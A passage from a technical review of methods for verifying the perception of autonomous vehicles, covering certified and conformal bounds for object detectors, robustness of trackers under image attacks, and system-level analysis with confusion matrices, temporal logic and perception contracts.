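The second sample justifies the ranges. If they still missed more than 1% of all possible noisy images, none of the 5,000 copies could have come from the 1% that need the widest ranges. The probability of that is 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²². The required number of copies doesn't grow with the number of outputs, because the program estimates only one factor.

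The program then checks NMS for every combination of values within the ranges. It looks for a candidate box that always has the right class, a high enough confidence and a good enough position. NMS might still delete this box in favour of a higher-scoring one, so the program also checks that every box that could replace it is well placed. If both checks pass, NMS always keeps at least one good box.

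Unlike the simpler argument in the section on pixel noise, this check can also succeed when the detector produces several near-identical boxes for one pedestrian, because it doesn't matter which of them is selected. An optimisation program takes 4.9 seconds per object on average for this step.

If the check fails, the optimiser returns a combination of output values that violates the requirement. The network may never produce that combination, so the program estimates how far it is from the network's real outputs, removes the region around it and repeats the check once. This raised the guaranteed IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model and the noise. The whole procedure takes 37,000 runs of the network per object.

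Liu and colleagues compare this favourably with two other methods, which would need over 11 million and over 100 million samples. But a simpler test gives the same guarantee for one object. An engineer can run the whole detector, including NMS, on 194 noisy copies of the image. If it finds the object every time, the engineer can be 98% confident that it would find the object in at least 98% of all such noisy images, because 0.98¹⁹⁴ is just under 0.02. The advantage of the ranges is that the engineer can check further requirements against them later without drawing new samples.

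The experiments covered medium and large versions of YOLOv3, v5, v8 and 11 on 100 COCO photographs with 527 labelled objects. To test the certificates, Liu and colleagues applied a million further random perturbations to each object. With YOLO11x and noise of one step, 390 objects passed this test, and the method had certified 94.9% of them. With two steps, 379 passed, and the method had certified 85.2% of them. The detector probably misses most of the remaining objects even without noise, since doubling the noise added only 11 failures.

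At one step, about four certified objects failed the test. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which would allow up to 20,000 failures in a million perturbations. Tests with larger noise were less informative because counterexamples appeared after very few samples.

Random noise can change a score far less than an attack of the same size. For example, suppose a score is a weighted sum of all 1.2 million pixel values, with weights that are equal in size but differ in sign. An attacker who may change each value by one step can make every change lower the score. The total drop is 1,920 times the standard deviation that uniform random noise of the same size causes, so no realistic number of random samples would come close to it.

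Experiments on real detectors, which are not linear, support the same conclusion. With a required IoU of 0.5, the guaranteed IoU differed on average by 0.42 to 0.53 from the IoU that an attack reached. The paper doesn't report which was higher. The guaranteed IoU can be the higher of the two because the bound ignores up to 2% of the noisy images, whereas a bound that held for every perturbation could not exceed the attack's result.

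### Enlarging boxes by past errors

Conformal prediction uses the detector's errors on real images instead of artificial noise. An engineer runs the detector on a calibration set of labelled images that were not used in training. For each object, she records how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true one. If the true box extends past the predicted box by 4 pixels on the left, 7 on the right and none at the top or bottom, the error is 7.

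Suppose she has 99 such errors and accepts a miss rate of 10%. She sorts them and takes the 90th smallest as the margin:

rank = (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

If the next object comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin. This argument requires no knowledge of the network or the error distribution.

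If the 90th error is 14 pixels, the software enlarges every box by 14 pixels on each side. A box 100 pixels wide grows to 128, and one 20 pixels wide grows to 48. A margin proportional to box size adds less to the small boxes of distant objects.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new objects. The errors in any one set of 99 may be unusually small and give too narrow a margin. For 95% of such sets, the true miss rate lies between roughly 5% and 17%. With 9,999 errors, it would lie between about 9.4% and 10.6%.

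A margin doesn't help if the detector reports no box. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), Andéol, Mossina and colleagues therefore calibrate the confidence threshold first, lowering it until the detector reports enough boxes. They then calibrate the margin and, separately, a set of possible classes for each box, such as "boat or plane".

Using the same calibration images for both stages would normally invalidate the ranking argument, because the threshold already depends on those images. Andéol and colleagues solve this by calibrating the margin with a slightly stricter threshold than the one they deploy. The deployed detector then reports at least as many boxes as the calibrated one, so its errors should be no larger. Extra boxes can occasionally increase the measured error by changing which box the program compares with each object, so the method replaces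 each error with a slightly pessimistic value that cannot increase when boxes are added.

The method was tested on COCO with two detectors, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for evaluation. The table shows results for DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a target error of 5% for location.

| What counts as a location error | Area of the enlarged box relative to the original | Measured error |
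|---|---|---|
| Share of the objects' area left uncovered | 1.06 | 5.1% |
| Share of objects not completely covered | 1.58 | 4.9% |
| Whole image, if too few of its objects are completely covered | 1.63 | 4.5% |

Boxes need little enlargement to cover almost all of an object's area, but they must be more than 50% larger to cover objects completely. The class sets also had a target error rate of 5% and contained 1.04 to 1.07 classes on average. The combined error for location and class was between 8.3% and 10.0%, within the limit of 10%.

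These good results depend on a very low confidence threshold. The detector reported an average of 19 boxes per image under the milder requirement on the number of boxes and 26 under the stricter one, while the COCO photographs that Liu and colleagues picked at random had about five labelled objects each. Most of the extra boxes are therefore probably duplicates or false detections. The guarantee does not limit these, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable.

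The figures are also the best that Andéol and colleagues obtained for each row, and many other combinations of settings gave far larger boxes. The researchers calibrated on COCO's validation images and acknowledge that this could violate the method's assumptions, because developers may have used those images to select the detector.

The error is averaged within each image, then across images. Missing one pedestrian in a crowd of 20 therefore counts as a 5% error for that image, while missing a lone pedestrian counts as 100%. If the engineer allows several objects to share one predicted box, a wide box around two pedestrians can count as covering both.

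### Attackers, weather and video

| Method | Images covered | Permitted failures | Detector runs per frame on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | every change to one image up to a given length | none, apart from sampling error | 2,000 |
| LipSSD | none with a certificate | no stated limit | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | random noise on one image | 2% of noisy images | 1 |
| Conformal prediction | new images from the same source as the calibration set | a chosen share, on average | 1 |

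Only median smoothing gives a guarantee against an attacker who chooses the input, and only if the attacker's change to the image stays within the permitted length. A sticker that changes 50 by 50 pixels by half the brightness range has a length of 43, which is 120 times the limit in the COCO experiment. The PAC guarantee permits failure on 2% of images, and an attacker can look for one of them. Conformal prediction assumes that nobody selects or alters the new images.

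A change in the weather affects the methods differently. A conformal margin calibrated in summer loses its guarantee in snow, and this cannot be seen from the enlarged boxes. Median smoothing computes new bounds for each image, so they remain valid in snow, but they concern only the stability of the output. If snow hides a pedestrian and the detector reports an empty road in nearly every noisy copy, the method certifies the empty road. The PAC method requires a labelled object in a recorded photograph, so an engineer would have to repeat it on photographs taken in snow. It also samples independent noise in each pixel, and real snowflakes would not behave like that.

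Conformal prediction is hardest to apply to video. Andéol and colleagues assume that the calibration images and the new image are independent, but nearby video frames are not. At 25 frames per second, a calibration set of 99 consecutive frames covers about four seconds and shows mostly the same objects. If the detector locates these objects to within 2 pixels, the margin will be 2 pixels, which may be far too small at the next junction.

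Taking one random frame from each of 99 separate drives restores independence between the samples, provided the drives are a fair sample. The guarantee then applies to one random frame of a new drive. A detector could still meet it if its boxes were too small in every frame of one drive in ten and in no frame of the other nine.

Random sensor noise is less of a problem here because it mostly changes from frame to frame. If the detector had at most a 2% chance of losing the object in each of five consecutive frames, and the noise were independent between frames, the chance of losing it in all five would be at most 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. However, the certificates of Liu and colleagues apply only to frames that someone has already recorded and labelled, so they do not cover new frames on the road.

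## Can a tracker be verified?

A proof that a detector is accurate on every frame of a video does not prove that the tracker follows the object. Suppose a verifier has shown that a pedestrian's detected box always has an IoU of at least 0.5 with her true box, which is 100 pixels wide. The detected box may still be 33 pixels too far left in one frame and 33 pixels too far right in the next. Both frames meet the 0.5 bound, but the two detected boxes have an IoU of only 0.2 with each other. If the tracker requires 0.3 for a match, it rejects the second box and gives the pedestrian a new identifier.

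A tracker has memory, so an error in one frame affects its estimates in later ones. It also has to match detections to tracks, and a small shift can change the match.

### How errors build up in the filter

Take a stationary object and a filter that moves its estimate 60% of the way towards each new detection (a gain of 0.6). Every detection is wrong by at most 5 pixels. The error then follows the rule

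new error = 0.4 × old error + 0.6 × detection error

If the estimate starts out exact, the largest possible error is 0.6 × 5 = 3 pixels after one frame, 0.4 × 3 + 3 = 4.2 after two and 4.68 after three. It never exceeds 5, because if the error is at most 5 in one frame, it is at most 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 in the next. This proof by induction holds for a video of any length and needs no copies of the network, only the 5-pixel limit on each detection's error.

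Filters for moving objects also estimate speed, and they can amplify detection errors. For example, a filter might add 0.3 times the gap between detection and prediction to its speed estimate in every frame. If the detections are 5 pixels too far left for six frames and then 5 pixels too far right for four, the position estimate ends up 6.5 pixels too far right. The error in the predicted position, which the tracker uses for matching, can reach 8.8 pixels.

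A verifier can calculate such limits easily if the matches between detections and tracks are fixed. A Kalman filter's gain changes over time, but it depends on the filter's noise settings and on which frames had a matching detection, not on where the detections were. With fixed matches, every estimate is therefore a weighted sum of detected positions, which bound propagation handles without any loss, but the matches are not fixed, and this makes the calculation difficult.

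### When a small shift swaps two objects

Suppose a tracker predicts two objects at positions 100 and 108 on a line, and both predictions are exactly right. Detection errors move the first object's detection to 105 and the second's to 103. The tracker picks the pairing with the smallest total distance:

| Pairing | Track at 100 | Track at 108 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 105 (distance 5) | 103 (distance 5) | 10 |
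| Swapped | 103 (distance 3) | 105 (distance 3) | 6 |

The tracker selects the swapped pairing, so the identities switch even though each detection moved only 5 pixels. If the detections move towards each other by equal amounts, the switch happens once each has moved more than 4 pixels.

Here the damage is temporary. With a gain of 0.6, the estimates move to 101.8 and 106.2. If the next detections are correct, the correct pairing has a total distance of 3.6 and the swapped one 12.4, so each track returns to its own object. The damage may last when two pedestrians walk past each other, because each track can continue with the wrong person.

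Common tracking metrics differ on whether a lasting identity swap is worse than a brief one. Suppose two people are in view for 100 frames and their identities swap halfway through. This produces two switches among 200 labelled boxes, so MOTA is 99%. If the identities instead swap for a single frame and then swap back, there are four switches and MOTA is 98%. IDF1, another metric that Adžemović describes, pairs each person with one track for the whole video, so it is 50% for the lasting swap and 99% for the brief one. Both cases would violate a requirement that forbids identity switches.

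If objects are far enough apart, one can prove that no switch ever happens. With the simple filter from above and detection errors of at most 5 pixels, this holds for two stationary objects more than 10 pixels apart. As long as every match so far has been correct, both estimates are within 5 pixels of the truth. The estimates and the detections are then both in the right order along the line, so the correct pairing scores best and the next match is correct too. With the filter that also estimates speed, two objects moving at the same speed need a gap of almost 18 pixels, because its predictions can be further off.

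The proof assumes that the detector finds both objects in every frame and reports nothing else. If the detector can miss one of the stationary objects, the tracker might assign the remaining detection to the wrong track unless the gap between the objects is more than 20 pixels.

People in a crowd are often too close together for error limits to determine a single match, so the verifier has to consider several ways of matching people to detections. Five people and five detections can be matched in 120 ways per frame, which gives about 10⁵² combinations over one second at 25 frames per second. Limits on the errors rule out many of these, but several remain possible when people pass close to each other.

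### Hiding vehicles from an aerial tracker

*Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) examines how detection errors affect a complete tracker. The tracker follows vehicles in aerial video that covers about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames per second. Each frame is 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, and a vehicle occupies less than 10 by 10 pixels.

Vehicles of this size have little visible shape, so the system detects them by their movement. It aligns the last four or five frames with the new one, combines them into a background image and marks the pixels in the new frame that differ from the background. A convolutional network classifies each moving patch as a vehicle or not, using a window of 21 by 21 pixels around the patch in the current frame and the three before it. If a patch is large or close to another one, a second network estimates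 where the individual vehicles are.

A Kalman filter follows one chosen vehicle. In each frame, it takes the detection nearest to its prediction if it lies within a search range. If no detection is in range, the filter continues along the predicted path and its uncertainty grows, which widens the search range for the next frame.

Sun and colleagues call the tracker reliable on a video if sufficiently small changes to the images never make the track deviate by more than a chosen limit. They looked for violations with DeepConcolic, a testing tool that generates inputs designed to exercise different parts of a network. The tool altered one to four consecutive frames so that the networks missed vehicles. The tracks were up to 30 frames long, and the attacks began between frames 5 and 20.

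The tracker recovered from some attacks, but others diverted the track to different vehicles. In one example, an attack on frames 11 and 12 caused a smaller deviation than an attack on frames 5 and 6, and the track eventually returned to its original course. This may be because the filter starts with a large uncertainty, so its search range is wider in the early frames.

In another example, altering frames 9 and 10 produced a larger deviation than altering frames 9, 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty added by the parts of the system outside the networks. A tester therefore cannot find the worst track by making every frame as bad as possible, because one more missed detection can keep the filter on its predicted path when it would otherwise have matched a neighbouring car.

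These cases are individual examples, and the paper doesn't report how often each outcome occurred. The tests were a form of falsification, so they could not show that the tracker was reliable.

### Robustness and resilience

An overlapping group then replaced the tests with an exhaustive search. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience*, describe their work as the first formal verification approach for state estimation systems, the class of systems that includes trackers. They separate two properties:

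- **Robustness** is the smallest change to the images that makes the track's total deviation, added up over all frames, exceed a tolerance.
- **Resilience** is the smallest peak deviation from which the tracker fails to recover, meaning that it is still off course at the end of the video.

A higher value is better for both. The deviation is the distance from the track the system produces without an attack, so a tracker that follows the wrong car from the start can still be robust.

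One verification method models the tracker as a transition system, a set of states linked by possible steps. Each state contains the Kalman filter's estimate and its uncertainty. In each step, the filter accepts one of the possible detections in the next frame, or none. Each step is weighted by how much the attacker must change the image to cause it. The steps are also ordered, because the filter takes the nearest detection, and an attacker who wants it to take the fourth nearest must hide the three nearer ones.

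In one scene, hiding a fourth vehicle as well as the first three raised the attack effort from 10.47 to 20.58 but hardly increased the deviation, because the filter only uses detections within its search range. In another, a single attack made the filter accept a car in the opposite lane. The filter's velocity estimate still pointed in the original direction, so the oncoming car was out of range in the next frame, and the track returned to the correct vehicle within four frames.

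The search follows every possible sequence of steps during the attack and then runs each resulting track to the end. Huang and colleagues report the full result for one scene, where the track has 20 steps and the attack covers steps 6, 7 and 8. The scene has 17 possible tracks, including the original. They set the tolerance to 120 for the total deviation and 1 for the final deviation. The table shows five of the attacked tracks, with deviations apparently in pixels.

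| Cost of attack | Total deviation | Peak deviation | Final deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 |
| 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 |
| 12.61 | 5,462.11 | 936.97 | 936.97 |
| 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 |
| 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 |

This track's robustness is 6.81, the size of the smallest attack that exceeds the tolerance. Its resilience is 53.65, the smallest peak deviation from which the tracker does not recover. The attack in the last row exceeds the tolerance for total deviation but the tracker recovers from it, so robustness and resilience are different properties. Of the 16 attacked tracks, eight exceed the tolerance for total deviation and six of those never recover.

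Two attacks with disturbances of almost equal size, 12.61 and 12.63, lead to total deviations of 5,462 and 7. The size of a disturbance is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the tracking error, and a verifier must follow the matches to deduce one from the other. The results depend very little on the chosen tolerances. Any limit on the total deviation between 25 and 530 gives the same robustness value, because no track with a disturbance smaller than 6.81 deviates by more than 24.75.

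The search covers all the matches in its model, but the sizes of the input changes come from attack programs. DeepFool and DeepConcolic find a change that hides a vehicle, but not necessarily the smallest one. Attacks weaker than 6.81 may therefore succeed, so that figure is only an upper limit on the tracker's robustness. A sound verifier could supply the missing lower limits. This may be feasible because the network that recognises vehicles has 21 × 21 × 4 = 1,764 inputs, far fewer than the reduced YOLO in the verification competition.

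The search also takes much more computation for longer attacks, because each additional frame multiplies the number of possible tracks. Huang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is NP-complete. Finding the set of attacked frames that produces a large enough total deviation with the least effort is a version of the knapsack problem, which here means choosing items that reach a minimum total weight at the lowest total price.

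A later version of the paper claims NP-completeness for resilience too, citing a general result about problems that minimise a maximum. The claim looks doubtful for a model whose states are listed explicitly, because a program could quickly delete every state that deviates by more than a given limit and check whether a bad final state is still reachable. In practice, though, the list of states is very long, since each sequence of matches leaves the filter in a different state.

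Huang and colleagues then gave the tracker a monitor that raises an alarm when the filter's uncertainty grows, as it does when no detection is within range. They also tracked each nearby vehicle with its own Kalman filter, so that a neighbour's detection is assigned to the neighbour's track and not to the main filter. SORT's one-to-one matching has a similar effect.

Together, the two changes eliminated all 16 attacked tracks in the scene, and the paper lists the robustness as infinite. Some of those tracks count as eliminated only because the monitor would have raised an alarm. Ordinary missed detections, such as when a lorry passes under a bridge, would also trigger that alarm. The extra filters worked less well on bends because each filter predicts motion in a straight line.

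The paper reports no improvement in resilience. Once a filter has followed another car for a while, it no longer stores anything about the original one. Huang and colleagues suggest using the vehicles' appearance and the road layout to recover the original track. SORT's successor already uses a neural network to compare appearance, but a proof would also have to cover that network's errors.

### Guaranteed links between frames

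A tracker can also output several possible matches, with a guarantee that the right one is usually among them. *Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2022) does this for Tracktor, which uses the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN, with a method related to conformal prediction.

The method links each box to every box of the same class in the next frame if their IoU is above a threshold. A calibration set of correctly labelled links determines that threshold. With a permitted miss rate of 0.5% and a confidence of 99%, the set needs at least 919 links, even if the method misses none of them.

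Li and colleagues used six pedestrian videos from MOT17, a standard tracking benchmark. They calibrated on the first half of each video and tested on the second half. The table compares their sets with simply keeping the one, two or three links with the highest IoU.

| Links kept | Correct link missing | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | 0.4% | 44.5% |
| Best link | 1.2% | 1.2% |
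| Best two | 0.4% | 50.2% |
| Best three | 0.4% | 66.8% |

The paper's formula for the last column describes an average number of wrong links, but the values seem to be the share of kept links that are wrong. If they are, the calibrated sets contain about 1.8 links for each correct one, so reducing the misses from 1.2% to 0.4% nearly doubles the number of links.

These figures assume perfect boxes. For a real detector, Li and colleagues add its permitted miss rate of 20% to the 0.5% for links, for a limit of 20.5%. The measured rate was 5.1%. However, a link needs the right box in both frames, and the detector can miss either one. Counting the miss rate once for each frame would give a limit of 40.5%, so the theorem apparently needs a further assumption about when misses occur.

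The guarantee applies to one pair of neighbouring frames, and it weakens quickly over a whole track. Even with perfect boxes, a miss rate of 0.5% per link could add up to 100% over 200 links, or eight seconds at 25 frames per second. With the 20.5% limit, the total exceeds 100% after five links, so the guarantee no longer provides any assurance. A real tracker may do much better because misses often cluster on the same difficult object, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

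The sets also don't determine which link is correct. In one of the paper's examples, Tracktor switches to another person while the set still contains a box around the right person. If every box had two possible successors, one second of video would allow almost 17 million paths, although many would pass through the same boxes. A motion planner could use the sets by treating every box on these paths as a place where the pedestrian might be. The sets are less useful to a tracker that has to report one identifier per person.

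Calibrating on one half of a video and testing on the other is also a weak check, because both halves show the same street and often the same people. As with conformal prediction, neighbouring frames do not count as independent examples.

Treating a whole track as one example would avoid this problem. An engineer could use conformal prediction to set a limit on a track's largest position error, calibrating it on one track from each of many separate drives. The limit would hold for an entire new track with the chosen probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends this general approach for state estimators, because the Kalman filter's own uncertainty is valid only under restrictive assumptions. The limit could be large, since one identity switch can cause an error of hundreds of pixels.

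Those assumptions also matter when a program monitors requirements on estimated tracks. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (2026) proposes a filter that predicts where a drone is likely to be over the next few steps and warns if the drone might violate a formula in Signal Temporal Logic. The formula's score also influences how much weight the filter gives each motion model. This may produce earlier warnings, but the position estimate then depends partly on the requirement it is used to check. The predictions are probabilistic and do not prove that the filter is following the right drone.

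### Trackers that learn the matching

Newer trackers such as MOTR and TrackFormer build on the detector DETR and learn both detection and association from data, instead of using a separate filter and matching step. For each tracked object, the network passes a list of learned numbers, called a query, from one frame to the next. The query that finds an object in the new frame also determines its identifier.

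Trackers that use learned queries lack the parts that are easiest to analyse. The proof about stationary objects needed a formula for the filter's error, and a learned query has no such formula. The search by Huang and colleagues needed a short list of detections for the filter to choose from, whereas a query can change continuously with every pixel. A verifier would have to pass ranges of values through the whole network for each frame, starting from the ranges of the previous frame's queries. Those ranges would probably widen from frame to frame until they allowed any identity.

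Statistical methods that treat a whole track as one example would still work, because they need only the tracker's output. Adžemović finds that trackers with hand-written matching rules do best in crowded scenes where people move in straight lines, while learned matching does better when the motion is complex. Simple motion models, which are the easiest to analyse, are therefore the least suitable for people who turn or stop suddenly.

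## How do perception errors bear on the safety of the whole vehicle?

Many detection errors make no difference to how a vehicle drives. A car that mistakes a litter bin for a traffic cone at the roadside drives past either way, while one that mistakes a pedestrian for a bin may fail to stop. An engineer can therefore specify the vehicle's behaviour instead of the detector's output. "Never hit a pedestrian" becomes

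□(distance to the nearest pedestrian > 0)

in linear temporal logic (LTL), which applies "always", "until" and the other basic operators to plain true-or-false statements. The formula refers to positions and needs no pixels or boxes. It is slightly too strict, because a parked car violates it if someone walks into the car. Requiring □(speed > 0 → distance > 0) avoids this.

Control engineers can prove such formulas for a controller that always receives correct object positions and classes. A real controller receives a detector's output, which is sometimes wrong, so the proof has to include a description of the detector's errors.

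### From a confusion matrix to a probability of stopping

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), describe the errors as probabilities. Their example is a car on a road of 65 cells. Its state consists of its cell x and its speed v in cells per step, and the speed can change by at most 1 per step. On the pavement beside cell 57 there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car has three requirements:

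- If there is a pedestrian, it must stop in cell 56: □(pedestrian → (x < 56 ∨ (x = 56 ∧ v = 0)))
- If there is no pedestrian, it must not stop there: □(¬pedestrian → ¬(x = 56 ∧ v = 0))
- It must never stop earlier: □¬(x < 56 ∧ v = 0)

A confusion matrix lists how often the detector reports each class for each true class. One of the matrices in the example is

| Detector reports | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
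|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

At each step, the controller acts on the current report. If the report is "pedestrian", the controller follows a plan for stopping in cell 56. If it is "other object", the car slows down by 1 until its speed is 1, and if it is "nothing", the car speeds up by 1 until it reaches its maximum speed.

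The car and the detector together form a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. The probability of moving from one state to another is the sum of the matrix entries for all detector reports that cause that move.

Suppose there is a pedestrian and the car starts in cell 1 at its maximum speed of 10. It needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is exactly the distance to cell 56, so it has to slow down at every step. For the first nine steps, the reports "pedestrian" and "other object" both achieve this, and their probabilities add up to 12/15. At the tenth step, only "pedestrian" brings the car to a halt. The probability of stopping is therefore

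(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

For most starting speeds there are many successful paths, and a program called a probabilistic model checker adds up their probabilities. Existing model checkers can handle chains with billions of states. In the example, slower cars are more likely to stop for the pedestrian, because they receive more reports on the way and can recover from a wrong one.

Formulas about vehicles are also easy to get wrong. The third formula, as printed in 2021, forbids stopping in cell 56 as well, which contradicts the first. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), the follow-up paper, corrects this but weakens the first formula to "if the car is in cell 56, its speed is 0". A car that jumps from cell 55 to cell 57 at a speed of 2 satisfies this formula but drives past the pedestrian. The 2021 paper describes its results as probabilities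 that the car stops, so its error probably affects only the printed formula.

### Why higher recall need not be safer

Developers of safety-critical detectors usually aim for high recall, so that few pedestrians are missed, and accept more false alarms. Badithela and colleagues tested this choice by constructing confusion matrices for different pairs of precision and recall. In their construction, when no pedestrian is present, a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 still reports one 30% of the time. With a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9, it does so about 3% of the time. A car that arrives at a speed of 1 stops needlessly after a single false report.

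Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but less likely to drive on when there was no pedestrian. No setting was best for both requirements.

The conclusion that higher recall isn't necessarily safer therefore depends on counting a needless stop as a safety failure. A needless stop can be unsafe if the driver behind doesn't brake in time, but the model contains no other vehicles. Nothing in the model justifies treating a needless stop as seriously as a failure to stop for a pedestrian, either. A car maker would probably set a separate limit for each.

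### Which detections the planner needs

A single confusion matrix treats a pedestrian 5 metres away like one at 50 metres. In the 2023 paper, Badithela and colleagues compute a separate matrix for each 10-metre band, and the Markov chain uses the matrix for the car's current distance from the pedestrian. They tested this with YOLOv3 on front-camera images from nuScenes. At low speeds, the calculated probability of meeting the requirements was roughly double that from a single matrix.

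The probability was still only about 20% for a car with a maximum speed of 1. Such a car can stop in one step, so it needs just one correct report at the end, and YOLOv3 found 31 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 metres (20%). This version of YOLOv3 was trained on COCO, so a detector trained on nuScenes would probably do better.

They also replaced individual objects with the statement "there is at least one pedestrian". A car has to stop for a group of five whether the detector finds one or all five, so counting every missed person makes the detector look worse than it is for deciding whether to stop. But the statement can also make the detector look better than it is. If the detector finds a person behind the car and misses one in front in the same distance band, the statement is still true for that band.

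Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* therefore divides each band into patches about as wide as a car and evaluates the statement in each patch. The table gives results within 10 metres for PointPillars, a lidar-based detector. The last two rows cover only bands or patches that contain pedestrians and no other objects.

| What the detector has to get right | Share correct |
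|---|---|
| Each pedestrian | 63.6% |
| Content of the whole distance band | 71.7% |
| Content of each car-width patch | 64.6% |

This detector finds between 60% and 66% of pedestrians in every distance band up to 40 metres, so distance matters little within that range. The evaluation includes no labelled pedestrians farther away. According to the chapter, the resulting probabilities are far from the failure probabilities of one in a million to one in a billion usually targeted for such systems.

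The 2023 results also overstate performance in empty scenes. Badithela and colleagues ignore detections that match no label, so their matrix for the nearest 10 metres contains 2,722 empty cases and no false pedestrians. Such false detections can make the vehicle violate the requirement not to stop for nothing.

### Three misses in a row

The Markov chain multiplies the probabilities of successive reports, which assumes that an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames, and the car hits a pedestrian only if the detector misses her three times in a row. If the frames are independent, the probability of a collision on each approach is 0.1³ = 0.001. If the misses always occur together, because something such as low sun blinds the camera in all three frames, the probability rises to 0.1, even though the confusion matrix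 is the same.

Assuming that frames are independent can also make a car look less safe than it is. If the car needs a correct report in all three frames, it succeeds with a probability of about 0.73 (0.9³) if the frames are independent, but 0.9 if a single cause makes all three reports right or wrong together. In the example where the car starts at a speed of 10, a detector that repeated its first report at every step would stop the car with a probability of 10/15, or about 67%, instead of 9%. An engineer therefore cannot assume that an estimate based on independence is cautious.

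Adding the previous frame's result to the chain's state helps account for the dependence between misses. If the first miss has a probability of 0.1 and a miss follows another miss with a probability of 0.7, the probability of three in a row is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The 0.7 has to come from video, because separate images don't show how often one miss follows another. A cause that lasts for minutes, such as fog, would need its own state in the chain. A tracker that bridges missed frames would also change the result, but Badithela and colleagues leave tracking to future work.

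### Perception contracts

Another approach is to first work out how large a perception error the controller can tolerate, then check how often the detector stays within that limit. Hsieh, Mitra and others developed this approach under the name "perception contracts".

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose it brakes as soon as its estimated distance to a pedestrian ahead falls below 35 metres. At 25 frames per second, it moves 0.8 metres between frames. If the estimate is never more than e metres too large, the car starts braking at a true distance of at least 35 − e − 0.8 metres. This has to be at least 25 metres for the car to stop in time, so e can be up to 9.2 metres.

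The contract is then that the network never overestimates the distance by more than 9.2 metres. It doesn't limit underestimates, because they only make the car brake early. The proof that the car stops in time relies only on the contract and the car's motion, so it remains valid if the developer replaces the network with another that meets the contract.

Engineers check separately whether the detector meets the contract, usually by comparing its distance estimates with measured distances in labelled recordings. A finding that 99.9% of the estimates are within the limit is statistical and applies to conditions like those in the recordings. Missing a pedestrian also violates the contract, because the detector then gives no estimate.

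The rate of violations can differ from the rate of crashes because one good estimate may be enough to trigger the brakes in time, and the camera records about 12 frames while the car covers the 10 metres between 35 and 25. If the controller uses tracks, the limit applies to the tracker's output, and the tracker can amplify detection errors.

A contract can also limit how often the detector fails. Badithela's thesis chapter requires the car to stop for a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units. For the controller in the example, the probability of stopping is at least 1.58r − 0.622 if the recall r is at least 0.6. Combining the two gives the requirement on the detector:

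r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

The detector needs a recall of 96% at a distance of 1 unit and 71% at 5 units. If one unit is a metre, PointPillars, which has a recall of 63.6% within 10 metres, would meet the requirement only at distances of about 6 metres or more.

The numbers illustrate the method and would not be acceptable for a real car. The system requirement sets a minimum stopping probability of only about 50% at 5 units and no minimum at 10 units. The controller's formula guarantees only 0.958 even for a perfect detector (r = 1), so no detector could satisfy a contract that required 99%. The formula's coefficients are also estimates from sampled confusion matrices, not proven bounds.

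### Searching for a crash

Knowing when perception errors matter also helps testers. In compositional falsification, proposed by Dreossi and others, a program simulates the car once with a perfect detector and once with one that is always wrong. If the car crashes only with the bad detector, the outcome of that scene depends on perception. The program then searches such scenes for images the real detector gets wrong, and simulates the whole car again to see whether it crashes. Tuncali and others use the numerical score of a temporal formula to steer a search of simulated traffic scenes towards violations. Developers can replay any crash these searches find and then fix its cause.

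### A network in place of the camera

To prove that a car or aircraft is safe in closed loop, where each action changes the next image, a verifier needs to know which images the camera can record in each state. Geometric formulas can determine these images for flat objects. For other scenes, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images.

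They use a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Its inputs are the vehicle's state and a few latent variables, which are numbers representing everything else that can vary. Connecting its output to the controller's input creates one large network that computes a steering command from the state and latent variables. The verifier's input is then ranges of a few numbers instead of ranges of pixels.

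Katz and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. The controller receives an image with 128 values, but the aircraft's state has only two, its distance from the centre line and its heading error. A program divides the possible states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, it bounds the steering commands the controller can give over all images the cGAN can generate from that cell, then works out which cells the aircraft can reach next. It repeats this until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

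The set grows too large because the program calculates the range of steering commands separately from the range of positions and so loses the link between them. As in interval bound propagation, the set then includes combinations that cannot occur, such as an aircraft at one edge of a cell steering as if it were at the other.

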